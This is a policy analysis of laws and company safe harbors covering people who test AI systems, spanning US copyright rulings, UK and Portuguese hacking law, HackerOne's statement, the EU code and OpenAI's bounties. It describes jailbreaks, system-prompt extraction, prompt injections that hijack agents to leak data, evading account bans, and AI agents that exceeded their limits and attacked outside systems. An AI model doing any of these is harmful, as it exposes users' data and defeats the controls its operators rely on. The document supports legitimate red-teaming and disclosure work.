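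The evidence showed harm to research but did not clearly link it to section 1201. One team left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main jailbreaking study partly because repeated attempts got its accounts suspended. Midjourney, which runs an image generator, twice banned an author of an article about its reproduction of copyrighted images. He opened two more accounts to finish the work, and Midjourney banned those too and kept the subscription fees. There was no sign that either company had threatened a claim under section 1201. Supporters of the exemption also cited OpenAI's accusation against the Times, but the Register found the accusation vague and not clearly linked to the section.

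The Register even thought that an exemption could backfire, because people might infer that any research outside it was illegal. That is a fair point, but an exemption would still reassure a nervous researcher more than the Register's view does. The Register described what was "unlikely" to violate the law on the evidence submitted, and a court could disagree.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the federal agency that advises the Copyright Office on these exemptions, has already argued that using a jailbreak to obtain a system prompt that the model was trained to withhold would be circumvention, though it agreed about new accounts and rate limits. Extracting hidden instructions is therefore legally doubtful under copyright law as well as under the hacking law.

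NTIA also asked the Register to interpret "security flaw or vulnerability" in the existing exemption to include biased or discriminatory outputs. The Register declined, partly because nobody had petitioned to expand that exemption. The Register's decision doesn't settle what the same phrase means in the Justice Department's policy, but AI testers can't use it to argue that the policy covers such outputs.

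Geiger and Chopra, writing for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, welcomed the ruling because researchers can cite it if a company threatens them under section 1201. They acknowledged that it left good-faith AI research without a clear safe harbor. Their summary lists prompt injection among the techniques that the Register cleared, which seems to overstate the ruling. The Register analyzed prompts that users type to get past guardrails. An injection aimed at somebody else's data is a different act, which the ruling does not clear.

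In the round now under way, the Register intends to recommend renewing all but one of the current exemptions, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). The exemption for repairing medical devices met opposition and must go through the full process again. The Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* (2026) shows that the security research exemption is among those up for renewal, so it should survive until October 2030. Petitions for new exemptions closed on August 24, 2026, and the Office has sorted them into ten classes. Supporters have until December 7 to submit evidence, opponents have until February 22, 2027, and replies are due on March 22. In 2024 the Register faulted researchers for not naming a single project that section 1201 had stopped, so anyone who wants an exemption for AI research will need to name one.

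### The new state laws

State AI legislation has done little for testers. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), by the disclosure advocates disclose.io, reviews ten measures in seven states, four of which had become law by August 2026, in California, Connecticut, Illinois and New York. They require large developers to take steps such as publishing safety frameworks and reporting serious incidents. None creates liability for researchers or a safe harbor for good-faith security research. Where the bills mention "good faith", the phrase applies to developers' statements or to whistleblowing employees.

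The disclose.io review, which is mainly about researchers who use AI to test other systems, argues that the bills could make their work harder. A developer with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks has one more reason to refuse any request that looks like hacking, and little reason to ask whether the user has permission. The review calls this an inference. The bills target catastrophes, most of them events with more than 50 or 100 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, and AI companies were refusing such requests before legislators drafted any of the bills. Such refusals do happen. When Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, investigated a break-in in July 2026, commercial models' guardrails blocked its first attempts at analysis, and it had to use an open model on its own machines.

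Connecticut's law has the most useful wording. It defines a cyberattack as access "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization" that damages data or a system. An authorized test is therefore not a cyberattack, although a developer may still block it. The definition does not specify who can authorize a test, which was the problem in Iowa.

The review recommends that other states copy this definition and add a sentence saying that nothing in the law requires developers to restrict good-faith research on systems the user is authorized to test. The added sentence would help a penetration tester who has a signed contract and wants an AI model's assistance, but not an outsider who wants to test the AI model itself without permission. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, could override many of the state rules and has no provision for security research.

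## Britain's Computer Misuse Act and the defense proposed in 2026

American federal prosecutors have a written policy against charging good-faith security researchers, but researchers in Britain have had to rely on less formal assurances. One researcher, whose company works with the police, told a senior officer about accessing a criminal's network during an investigation. According to The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, the officer said not to worry, because prosecutors would consider the public interest. Researchers say nobody can build a business or buy insurance on that basis. In December 2025 the government promised to write a defense into the law, but the version that emerged in May 2026 would protect very few people and hardly help anyone who tests AI.

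### What section 1 forbids

Parliament passed the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* after two men got into Prince Philip's electronic mailbox and the courts decided that forgery law did not cover it. Under section 1, a person commits a crime by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to gain access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorized and the person knows it. The person doesn't have to succeed, or to take or damage anything. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

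Access is unauthorized if the person has no right to control it and no consent from anyone who does. The prosecution has to prove that the tester meant to gain access and knew it was unauthorized. If testers attack a server because they believe a client who wrongly says it owns the server, they have not committed this offense. A good motive is no defense and can affect only the decision to prosecute and the sentence. A motion in the UK Parliament states that the Act therefore "inadvertently criminalises essential research into cyber threats".

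In 2005, a London court convicted Daniel Cuthbert, a security consultant, under section 1 of the Act and fined him £400, although the judge expressed regret at having to do so. Cuthbert had donated money through a tsunami appeal's website, begun to suspect that the site was fake, and altered a web address to see whether he could reach files outside the public pages. The attempt failed but set off an alarm.

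Consent to one kind of access does not cover another. In 1999 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that an American Express employee who had permission to open certain customers' accounts had gained unauthorized access by opening others. By the same reasoning, a patient's permission to use a clinic's chatbot does not extend to other patients' records, so a tester who fetched them by prompt injection would almost certainly commit an offense. It is less clear whether a jailbreak typed into the tester's own account is an offense. The company has agreed to let the tester use the chatbot, so a prosecutor would have to argue that adversarial prompts are a different kind of access because the terms of service forbid them. That argument seems weak, but a tester who has read the terms cannot be sure that a court would reject it.

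### The campaign for a defense

The CyberUp Campaign, a coalition that wants the Act to protect legitimate security work, wrote to Prime Minister Boris Johnson in June 2020. That November it reported that 80% of security professionals worried about being prosecuted for doing their jobs. Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill* chronicles what followed, mostly consultations and failed amendments. The Labour Party proposed a public interest defense while in opposition, but once it was in government, its science minister, Patrick Vallance, rejected a similar amendment in January 2025 because criminals might exploit it as a loophole.

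The government changed course on December 3, 2025, when the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said it was looking at a "statutory defence" that would let researchers find and share vulnerabilities. A statutory defense is a protection in an act of Parliament that a defendant can use in court to avoid conviction. It does not necessarily prevent an investigation. Police came to the door of Simon Whittaker, a security consultant in Belfast, after they mistakenly connected his research to WannaCry, the malicious software that spread around the world in 2017. A statutory defense might have helped him if he had been tried, but the police could still have visited him.

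Members of Parliament then tried to use the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which tightens security duties on essential services, to press the government to act faster. On February 24, 2026, a committee debated two new clauses. One would have required ministers to review whether the Computer Misuse Act helps or hinders the security of the systems that the bill regulates. The other, from the Conservative spokesman Ben Spencer, would have required a review within 12 months of the need for a statutory defense, according to TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026). Neither clause would have changed the Act. CyberUp Campaign's *Latest News* reports that the sponsors withdrew both clauses after ministers gave assurances about the government's direction.

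In the King's Speech of May 13, 2026, which set out its plans for new laws, the government placed the reform in a National Security Bill aimed mainly at hostile states and other dangerous groups. In the briefing notes, the government promised to "unlock the power of cyber security professionals" and proposed Cyber Crime Risk Orders, which could restrict what suspected cybercriminals may do. The Record's *UK moves to shield security researchers in cybercrime law overhaul* reported that the government had not yet published draft legislation.

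The similarly named *National Security (State Threats) Bill 2026* became an act on July 8, but it is a separate measure that lets ministers designate bodies that threaten Britain on behalf of foreign powers. Six days later the House of Lords debated the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and the Earl of Effingham, speaking for the Conservatives, complained that it did nothing about the Computer Misuse Act. His party was in office for the first four years of the CyberUp Campaign and did not reform the Act either. In *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform in CSR Bill*, published the week after the debate, the campaign still expected the reform to come in a "forthcoming" National Security Bill. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on November 24, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications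 challenges* (2026).

### What the government proposed in May

People briefed by officials described the conditions of the proposed defense to The Record a week after the King's Speech. Their account is not the text of a bill, and the Home Office said it was still refining the proposal.

The defense would apply only to scanning internet-facing systems. A scanner sends routine requests to internet addresses to see which machines answer and what software they run, and it can compare the results with lists of known flaws. Commercial services such as Shodan and Censys already do this continuously from outside British jurisdiction. Researchers would have to stop as soon as they identified a vulnerability, so they could not confirm it or find out how serious it was. They would also have to do the work personally, so a senior tester could not direct junior staff, which is how most security firms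 operate.

Finally, only British nationals with accreditation from the UK Cyber Security Council would qualify. The council is the only body that can award chartered status in cyber security. Officials said about 300 people held the accreditation, or 0.4% of a workforce of nearly 70,000.

The government apparently fears that a broad defense would give criminals legal cover. This fear has some merit, because an intruder caught before stealing anything can look much like a researcher and easily claim to be one. Accreditation would give a court a quick way to reject the claim, and a professional body could discipline members who misbehaved.

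Industry critics reply that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States are all less restrictive, and that none has reported trouble prosecuting cybercriminals as a result. This lack of complaints is decent evidence against the loophole argument, but it is only a lack of complaints, and much of the American protection is only a charging policy. The critics have a stronger argument that the accreditation rule would exclude bug bounty hunters, academics, hobbyists and employees of small firms, who report a significant share of the world's vulnerabilities. Some experts called the rule "pay to play". Jen Ellis, a policy consultant who advises the government, said that such requirements would "criminalise the individual, not the act".

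Some of the people briefed suspected that the government mainly wanted to fix its own legal problem. They recalled officials acknowledging in meetings that the Act was constraining the police and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on security. The Centre told The Record that its activities comply with the law, but declined to say how many of its staff have chartered status.

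### Applying the conditions to AI

A public chatbot is an internet-facing system, but talking to it is not scanning in the usual sense. A scanner mostly records information that a machine exposes, whereas a jailbreak is meant to make the machine misbehave. The closest case is probably a program that sends the same thousand test prompts to many chatbots and records the answers, which a lawyer could call a scan. It would be much harder to call a long conversation a scan when the tester adapts each message to the last reply, as Clark did when posing as troubled teenagers. Ellis understood the proposal to cover scanning for known vulnerabilities, which would exclude most such work because AI testers are often looking for failures that nobody has listed.

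The duty to stop at the first discovery is worse for AI than for ordinary software, because a chatbot may fail only some of the time. Suppose a medical chatbot gives a dangerous answer to a certain question in 5% of attempts. A tester who must stop at the first dangerous answer learns only how many attempts it took. If it took four, the tester would estimate a failure rate of one in four. Over many such tests, these estimates would average about 16%, three times the true rate, because early failures produce very high estimates. If the company then tried the same question 20 times to check the report, it would have a 36% chance of seeing no dangerous answer, in which case it could dismiss the report in good faith.

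A tester might argue that one bad reply is only a hint, and that the vulnerability is not "identified" until the failure recurs. That reading is sensible but risky to rely on in a criminal court. The stopping rule makes sense for other flaws. If a prompt injection reveals a real patient's record, one result is enough, and repeating the attack would only expose more patients. A better rule would require testers to stop at the first sign of real personal data or harm to a user, but let them repeat tests that endanger nobody.

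It is also unclear what testing "personally" would mean when a researcher uses an AI agent. The condition cannot exclude all automation, because software does the scanning even when a person starts it. But an agent that chooses its own targets and methods is more like a junior colleague than a scanner, and the proposal would not let an accredited researcher delegate to a colleague. The Record reports that the proposal does not address AI agents. Sabeen Malik of the security company Rapid7 told Computer Weekly that defenders need "agentic red-teaming" at machine speed, and wants a public interest defense that would allow it. Rapid7 has a commercial interest in such a defense, but attackers already use these tools.

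There is still good reason to hold a human accountable for the test, especially since AI agents went beyond their limits and attacked outside systems in 2026. The law could do this by making a named person responsible for setting an agent's scope, watching it and being able to stop it, without requiring that person to type every command.

A chartered security professional is qualified to find an open database but not necessarily to tell whether a chatbot's reply to a suicidal teenager is dangerous. Many of the people best placed to test medical AI are clinicians, few of whom are likely to seek a cybersecurity charter. A sensible accreditation rule might allow a clinician and a chartered professional to test as a team, but under the May proposal the chartered member would apparently have to do all the testing.

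### Portugal's conditions

On December 4, 2025, the day after Jarvis's announcement, Portugal published a decree that mainly implemented European Union cybersecurity rules but also added Article 8-A to the country's cybercrime law. The article exempts researchers from punishment for unlawful access and interception if they meet certain conditions. The British bill closest to that decree is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. CyberUp Campaign's *CyberUp Launches Report Showing UK Lagging Behind Peer Nations* argues that legislation of this kind can be used to modernize an older criminal law.

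| Condition | Britain's proposal, May 2026 | Portugal's Article 8-A |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council | Anyone who meets the other conditions |
| Purpose | Security research | Solely to find vulnerabilities the researcher did not create, and to improve security by disclosing them |
| Methods | Scanning internet-facing systems | Whatever is strictly necessary and harmless, but no denial-of-service attacks, social engineering, phishing, password theft or malware |
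| When to stop | On identifying a vulnerability | No fixed point, but nothing beyond what is needed to find the vulnerability |
| Who does the work | The accredited person | No special rule |
| Reporting | No condition reported | At once, to the system's owner, anyone responsible for personal data in it, and the national cybersecurity center |
| Payment | No condition reported | Nothing beyond normal professional pay |
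| Data | No condition reported | Lawful handling of personal data, confidentiality, and deletion within ten days of the repair |

The Portuguese conditions mostly concern what researchers do, and they address the British government's worry better than a list of 300 names would. The exemption covers a student who finds a flaw, touches nothing else and reports it the same day, but not an intruder who copies a database and tells nobody, even if the intruder has a certificate.

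Article 8-A also suits AI testing better, though not perfectly. A researcher could reasonably argue that repeating a prompt is necessary to establish an intermittent flaw, as long as the load does not disrupt the service. Researchers should also be able to comply with the rule on personal data by attacking a chatbot from one account and keeping invented data in another. But the ban on social engineering, which normally means deceiving people, could be a problem because many jailbreaks use the same tricks on a model, such as a false identity or an invented emergency. A court would have to decide whether the ban covers deceiving a chatbot.

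The reporting and deletion rules are written for flaws that have one owner and a definite fix. When a hospital's chatbot runs on a model rented from a developer, the hospital may be unable to fix a flaw and the developer may never hear of it, so a careful researcher would report it to both. The developer may also make a failure rarer without eliminating it, which makes it unclear when the ten days begin. If the deletion rule covers transcripts, researchers could have to delete the evidence others need to check their findings.

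Article 8-A has the same gap as the American charging policy. It protects the search for a "vulnerability", and Portuguese courts might not apply that word to dangerous medical advice.

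## Safe harbor proposals for AI researchers, from 2024 to 2026

An AI company can protect people who test its systems, without new legislation, by publicly promising not to sue them or close their accounts. Software companies have long promised not to sue people who look for security flaws. Since 2024, a group of researchers has pressed AI companies to make both promises, and to cover testing for harmful answers as well as security flaws.

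### The 2024 proposal

The campaign began in March 2024 with *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and 21 colleagues, 2024), which reviewed the policies of seven companies. Six had terms of service that forbade much of what a red team does, such as jailbreaking a model. The table shows what each company offered researchers in early 2024. Some of these rules have changed since.

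| Company | Legal protection for researchers | Appeal against a suspension |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research and, from late January, academic research on model safety | Yes |
| Anthropic | Security research only, at the company's sole discretion | None found |
| Meta | Security research only, at the company's sole discretion | None found |
| Cohere | Permission for stress tests if the tester reports bad outputs, but no explicit legal promise | None found |
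| Google | None found | None found |
| Inflection | None found | Yes |
| Midjourney | None found | Yes |

Some of the proposal's authors wrote in a post for the Knight Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, that OpenAI added the words about model safety after reading an early draft. They thought the new wording was still ambiguous about which activities it protected.

To the authors' knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts over research in the public interest. The authors withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders can't check them. The exception is an artist whom Midjourney repeatedly banned for investigating its copying of copyrighted images. Midjourney also warned in its terms that if a user knowingly infringed copyright and cost the company money, "we're going to come find You".

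The evidence that such rules deter research comes from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues. They admit that this sample leaves out people who were too afraid to start, so it could understate the problem. They also wanted these protections for their own work, which could lead them to overstate it. They describe researchers choosing milder attacks to avoid trouble. Much of the research also used Meta's Llama 2, which anyone could download and attack on their own computer without risking an account. Testing a downloaded model is a sensible way to study it, but cannot show what happens in a product with its own filters and millions of users.

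Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two commitments. One was a legal safe harbor, under which a company would promise not to threaten or sue good-faith researchers who follow its disclosure policy. The company would treat their work as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, make no claim under section 1201 of the copyright law, and waive any terms of service that conflicted with the research. If someone else sued a researcher, the company would make it known that the research was in good faith.

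Under a technical safe harbor, the company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalize researchers' accounts. It would offer a transparent appeal, restore accounts it had wrongly suspended, and never restrict research because the findings might hurt its interests. Researchers need this commitment in addition to legal protection because a company can end a study by suspending an account, without suing anyone. Many researchers also use the same account for other work, so a ban can disrupt more than one project.

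In return, researchers would accept duties taken largely from computer security:

- They test only the systems in scope.
- They report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or for as long as publishing them would be illegal.
- They do not violate privacy, disrupt the system, destroy data or spoil the service for other users.
- They do not deliberately access other people's data. If a flaw exposes such data, they stop, report it at once and delete their copies.

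The duty to stop applies when testers find somebody's data, so they can keep testing after they find a flaw. For example, a tester could repeat a prompt 100 times to see how often a chatbot gives a dangerous answer. The British proposal of May 2026 would apparently not allow this. The duty not to degrade the service is vaguer, because nobody has settled how many automated prompts are too many.

Neither commitment protects researchers from criminal charges. A company can call a test authorized, which should help under the hacking law, but it cannot legalize generating an image that the law bans outright. Longpre and colleagues wanted governments to address that risk through legislation or policy statements like the Justice Department's.

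More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal, but companies were slower to act. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, who co-wrote the proposal, reported in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (June 2024) that several companies had said they would not change their policies until the government made them. They blamed cautious legal departments and asked Congress to act. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief based on the same review, still reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

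### When one flaw affects many companies

Researchers who are protected from lawsuits still need to know where to report the flaws they find. "In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough" (2025), by Longpre and 33 co-authors, addresses this problem. It repeats the call for legal and technical safe harbors and proposes a standard report form with the details a company needs to reproduce a flaw and decide how urgent it is. It also proposes a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass reports to every company affected and keep a public record of how each responded. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) summarizes these recommendations.

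The center is meant for flaws that transfer from one system to another, which often happens when developers use similar data or designs. It could have caught cases like the training-data leak that researchers reported to OpenAI and that later appeared in Google's models. Johnson, the Knight Institute's policy director, notes that many researchers tell only one developer about a flaw, or nobody. Others post their jailbreaks on social media. Longpre called the situation "a little bit of the Wild West" in an article excerpted in MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*.

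The next step was to build a reporting form. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by developers, security bodies and public databases. Their forms had from 7 to 53 fields, and only three of the systems let reporters stay anonymous. Most systems asked for the model's name but had no standard fields for other details the developer needs, such as the version and whether the reporter reached it through a website or another company's product. If a hospital chatbot runs on a rented model, those details would help the hospital and the developer work out which of them has to fix the flaw.

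FLARE-AI has six required fields and up to 30 in all, and shows reporters only the questions that apply to their case. It produces a report that can go to several developers, security bodies and databases. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that reporting a flaw to a dozen organizations by hand could take a day or more. At its release on July 1, 2026, the tool was still a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organizations. To reach others, reporters had to download their report and send it themselves.

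Reporting a flaw widely makes legal protection more important. A researcher who sends one jailbreak to six companies gives each a written account of how to break its terms of service, and one company's promise of legal protection does not bind the other five. FLARE-AI helps by allowing anonymous reports, but an anonymous researcher can't easily answer follow-up questions or take credit. Each additional recipient could also leak the flaw before the others have fixed it.

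### HackerOne's statement, clause by clause

On January 20, 2026, the bug bounty company HackerOne (2026) announced a ready-made safe harbor for AI research. Its customers can adopt the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, which is about a page long, and display a banner on their HackerOne profile.

Good-faith AI research means using an AI system to test, evaluate, investigate or correct "a potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome". The researcher must work in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public. The phrase "unintended outcome" makes this definition broader than the Justice Department's policy, and plainly covers dangerous medical advice.

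The definition is narrower about results, which researchers must use primarily to improve the security or safety of the AI system or its users. This requirement suits research on a medical chatbot that talks to patients, but it fits less well when a hiring tool prefers men, because the user is the employer and the people harmed are the applicants. Research into copyright infringement, such as the work that got the artist banned from Midjourney, may not qualify at all.

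HackerOne also lists conduct that may not count as good faith, such as withholding findings until somebody pays, doing unnecessary damage, taking sensitive data, and copying the system to build a competing product. It advises researchers who are unsure to ask the company first.

An adopter exempts good-faith research, "on a limited basis", from any terms of service that would interfere with it. The text doesn't explain how limited the exemption is. A researcher could reasonably read it to mean that the company will not ban an account for jailbreaking, since the rule against jailbreaking no longer applies. But the text doesn't mention accounts, suspensions or appeals, so it is mostly a legal safe harbor and at best implies a technical one.

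The adopter promises not to sue the researcher or report them, even for bypassing technological measures that protect the system. This addresses section 1201, at least for claims by the adopter itself. The promise not to report researchers also helps because, although the adopter cannot stop a prosecutor from bringing charges, prosecutors are much less likely to hear about a jailbreak if the adopter doesn't tell them. If someone else takes legal action, the adopter will make known that the research was in good faith, provided that the researcher asks and the adopter has the information. A similar written commitment to vouch for testers could have helped DeMercurio and Wynn in Iowa.

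All these promises apply to research "reported to us while this program is active". They therefore seem not to protect someone who publishes without reporting to the company, or someone who finishes a test while the program is running but reports it after the program closes. The statement sets no deadline after which a researcher may publish, so the timing depends on the company's other rules.

The promises cover only AI systems that the adopter owns or controls, with an explicit warning that third parties are not bound. The Iowa courthouse case raised the same problem. If a hospital adopted the statement for its patient chatbot, it could authorize tests of its own instructions, filters and records. But every jailbreak typed into the chatbot would also go to the underlying model, whose developer would have promised nothing. The developer could complain that the tester had broken its usage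 policy, or suspend the hospital's account, which would take the chatbot away from patients. The hospital would need the developer's written agreement before it could truthfully tell researchers that the whole system was open to testing.

It is unclear who has adopted the statement. Neither HackerOne's announcement nor CyberScoop's report names any adopters. The announcement lists well-known customers, including Anthropic and General Motors, but only as users of HackerOne's services in general. To check whether a company has adopted the statement, a researcher has to look for the banner on that company's profile, and should save a copy of the terms before testing.

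### What Europe's code promises evaluators

Developers of the most capable AI models can also make promises to testers by signing the European Union's *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose AI. The AI Office's final text came out on July 10, 2025. Signing is voluntary and helps a developer show that it meets its duties under the EU's AI Act. The terms for outside testers are in the chapter on systemic risks, the large-scale dangers that the most capable models may pose.

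Signatories agree to give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model on the market. The evaluators also get the model's written reasoning, if available, and the version with the fewest safeguards, both of which ordinary users can rarely get. The version with the fewest safeguards lets evaluators study what an attacker could do after a jailbreak, without having to find one first. A signatory doesn't have to provide this access for a model that counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed.

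Signatories also agree not to train their models on the tests without permission, and to take no "legal or technical retaliation" against the evaluators for testing or publishing. The words "or technical" make this closer to the 2024 proposal than HackerOne's statement is. The evaluators have to meet five conditions:

- They do not deliberately disrupt the model's availability, unless they have permission.
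- They do not deliberately access, change or use confidential user data in violation of EU law. If they come across such data, they collect only what they need, share none of it and delete it as soon as the law allows.
- They do not deliberately use their access for anything that poses a significant risk to public safety.
- They do not use their findings to threaten anyone, although disclosure on an agreed timetable does not count as a threat.
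- They follow the company's published procedure for disclosing flaws.

The company can't use that procedure to delay publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings. That is six weeks, much shorter than the 90 days usual in security. The company may take longer in exceptional cases, for example if publication would materially increase the systemic risk, but the measure doesn't specify who decides which cases are exceptional.

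The main weakness is that companies choose the evaluators. They have to publish their selection criteria, but the promise against retaliation appears to cover only the people they select. It would not protect someone like Clark, who signs up to a chatbot as an ordinary user. The code also binds only companies that provide models, not a clinic that rents one, and a chatbot's bad advice to a single patient is probably not a systemic risk. Still, a signatory that retaliated against an evaluator would weaken its case that it was complying with the AI Act, while a company that breaks a promise on its website faces no such consequence.

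### Attackers who pose as researchers

Longpre and colleagues raised an objection to their own safe harbor proposal. A person who asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent can always claim to be testing it, and if companies had to accept that excuse, the safe harbor would protect the people that usage policies exist to stop.

Their first answer is that protection under a safe harbor depends on what people do, which a court can judge afterward. An impostor who gets the recipe, reports nothing and sells it has broken the conditions, so the company can sue as it could before. This answer is convincing for the legal safe harbor, because lawsuits come after the event anyway.

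Judging good faith after the fact works less well for accounts. A company has to decide whether to ban someone while the suspicious messages are still coming in, and a later finding of bad faith can't retrieve harmful instructions the model has already given. But the company can leave the filters on while it keeps the account open, and a researcher studying the safeguards needs them on. A technical safe harbor gives an impostor more attempts before a ban, which matters because a jailbreak that fails nine times may work on the tenth.

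Longpre and colleagues suggest that researchers register in advance, giving their names, institutions, account keys, topics and dates. If the company's systems flagged an account, staff would look for a matching registration and could suspend the account if they found none. Otherwise, they would check whether the messages fitted the stated topic and whether the researcher had followed the disclosure rules. If the company was still worried, it could suspend the account and call the researcher's supervisor. The researcher could then appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, who would decide within about 30 days.

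Independent bodies, such as universities or nonprofits, could also vet researchers from the start, issue traceable keys to those they approve, and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan has played a similar role in giving researchers access to Meta's social media data. Longpre and colleagues concede that this arrangement could fail if companies accept only a few partners or exclude their critics.

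Vetting by institution would probably stop most criminals, but it would also exclude some good researchers. The artist whom Midjourney banned would have struggled to qualify under a system based on university affiliation. Registration also lets a company treat testers differently from the public, because it knows which accounts are theirs. An independent body could reduce this problem by keeping the register and letting the company check a name only after flagging the account.

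Klyman and colleagues go further and argue that safety testing adds no risk, because hostile governments will find the flaws anyway. This claim is too strong, because although some attackers will find a given flaw without help, others will find it only after somebody publishes it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, want much more openness from companies but still warn against posting a powerful jailbreak before there is a fix. The duty of confidentiality in the 2024 proposal addresses most of this concern if researchers obey it. The proposal acknowledged that the trade-off needs more evidence.

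### The company as judge

Researchers worry that a company will call honest work bad faith because the results are embarrassing. In 2024 Meta and Anthropic both reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide who was acting in good faith, so either could withdraw its promise of protection after reading a critic's findings. Longpre and colleagues thought the most important condition of a legal safe harbor was that companies give up this power.

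HackerOne's AI statement names no one to settle disputes, though it does not claim sole discretion. HackerOne still maintains an older safe harbor for security research, which refers disagreements about good faith to common best practices. That is reasonable because security testers broadly agree on those practices. AI researchers had no such agreement in 2024, and differed even on whether to notify a company before publishing.

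Such a promise still has some value without a neutral judge. If an adopter sued a researcher anyway, a court would decide the case, and the adopter's own statement would be strong evidence that the research was authorized. Account bans are harder to challenge because a researcher would have to sue to get the account back, and few would bother. An independent appeal therefore matters more for the technical safe harbor than for the legal one.

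Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest how such an appeal might work in a related dispute over how serious a jailbreak is. An independent expert would review the company's grade. The company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to count each overruling in published statistics. Later, a third-party clearinghouse would check the identity of people submitting jailbreaks, grade the reports and notify every affected company at once, with a limited period of secrecy. The same body could reasonably rule on good faith. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave still thought existing safe harbors might not clearly cover jailbreaks, because companies often exclude jailbreaks from their security channels.

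Publicity puts some pressure on companies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) includes an indicator for whether a developer discloses its policy on legal action against good-faith evaluators. However, a company could satisfy the indicator as worded by openly reserving the right to sue.

A law would protect researchers better than a company's voluntary commitment, because the company could not withdraw the protection or decide for itself when it applied. Klyman and colleagues wanted Congress to extend the proposed Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which has a safe harbor for research on social media, to cover generative AI. Legislation may also be the only way to reach some companies, which had said they would act only if forced to.

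### Safe harbors for the companies themselves

People also use "safe harbor" for rules that protect AI companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) discusses both kinds, but its main subject is auditors who examine a developer's safety claims using confidential information. An auditor is usually much smaller than the developer and could be ruined by one lawsuit over a critical report that hurt the developer's share price. Auditors might therefore turn down the riskiest systems, which most need an audit.

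Brundage and colleagues recommend protecting auditors and good-faith researchers from lawsuits and account suspensions, on conditions much like those in the 2024 proposal. They also want any safe harbor to avoid a liability gap that the earlier proposal did not mention. If the law excused the auditor from liability and the developer could blame the auditor, nobody would be liable for harm that the audit should have caught.

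Their glossary also applies the term to organizations that find, disclose and correct their own violations. In that sense, a safe harbor protects the company whose product failed. A related idea is to shield developers from liability if they submit to an audit. Brundage and colleagues are wary of this, and say that a broad shield in return for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off. In April 2026, OpenAI testified in favor of SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm. Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card", and OpenAI later retreated from its position.

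Legal protections for researchers and for companies affect each other. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that a company may be reluctant to acknowledge a report of a dangerous flaw, because an injured person could later use the record to prove that the company knew. A researcher could then be fully protected for sending a report that the company has a legal reason not to answer. A narrow safe harbor for companies that record a flaw, report it and fix it quickly might remove that reason. If it also covered companies that recorded the flaw but didn't fix it, a patient harmed by the chatbot could lose the right to sue.

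## What OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies allow outsiders to test

OpenAI and Anthropic both run public bounties that pay outsiders for finding security flaws, but a researcher who wants payment for getting dangerous content out of a model usually needs the company's approval first. Anyone can report a bad answer to either company, but the companies rarely give clear permission to look for such answers, which is what a tester of medical chatbots needs most.

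### OpenAI's public bounties

OpenAI opened its first bug bounty in April 2023, with rewards from $200 to $20,000. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI teams with Bugcrowd to offer cybersecurity bug bounty program* (2023) reported that the program covered only security. Bugcrowd, which hosts the bounty, explained that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". According to TechTarget, people who found such issues had to report them through a separate form.

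Nearly three years later, on March 25, OpenAI (2026) began paying for some of them through a public Safety Bug Bounty, which covers flaws that could cause real harm without being security vulnerabilities. Much of the program concerns agents. Researchers can report a prompt injection that hijacks someone's agent to leak data or do something harmful, or an agent that takes forbidden actions on OpenAI's own website at scale. Other harmful actions by an agent count if the harm is plausible and material. If a test involves third-party tools connected to the agent, the tester must also follow the terms set by the tools' owners.

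The bounty also covers leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and ways around its account controls, including bans. This doesn't mean that a banned researcher may get around the ban to finish a study.

OpenAI requires a hijacking attack to work at least 50% of the time. This threshold saves staff from chasing failures they cannot reproduce and makes it easier to tell whether a fix has worked. But OpenAI's announcement does not specify the number of attempts, which affects how reliable the result is. If staff tried an attack ten times and its true success rate was exactly 50%, it would have a 38% chance of succeeding fewer than five times. The model may also change between the tester's attempts and the company's. Brundage and colleagues list mid-evaluation updates among the practical obstacles for outside evaluators.

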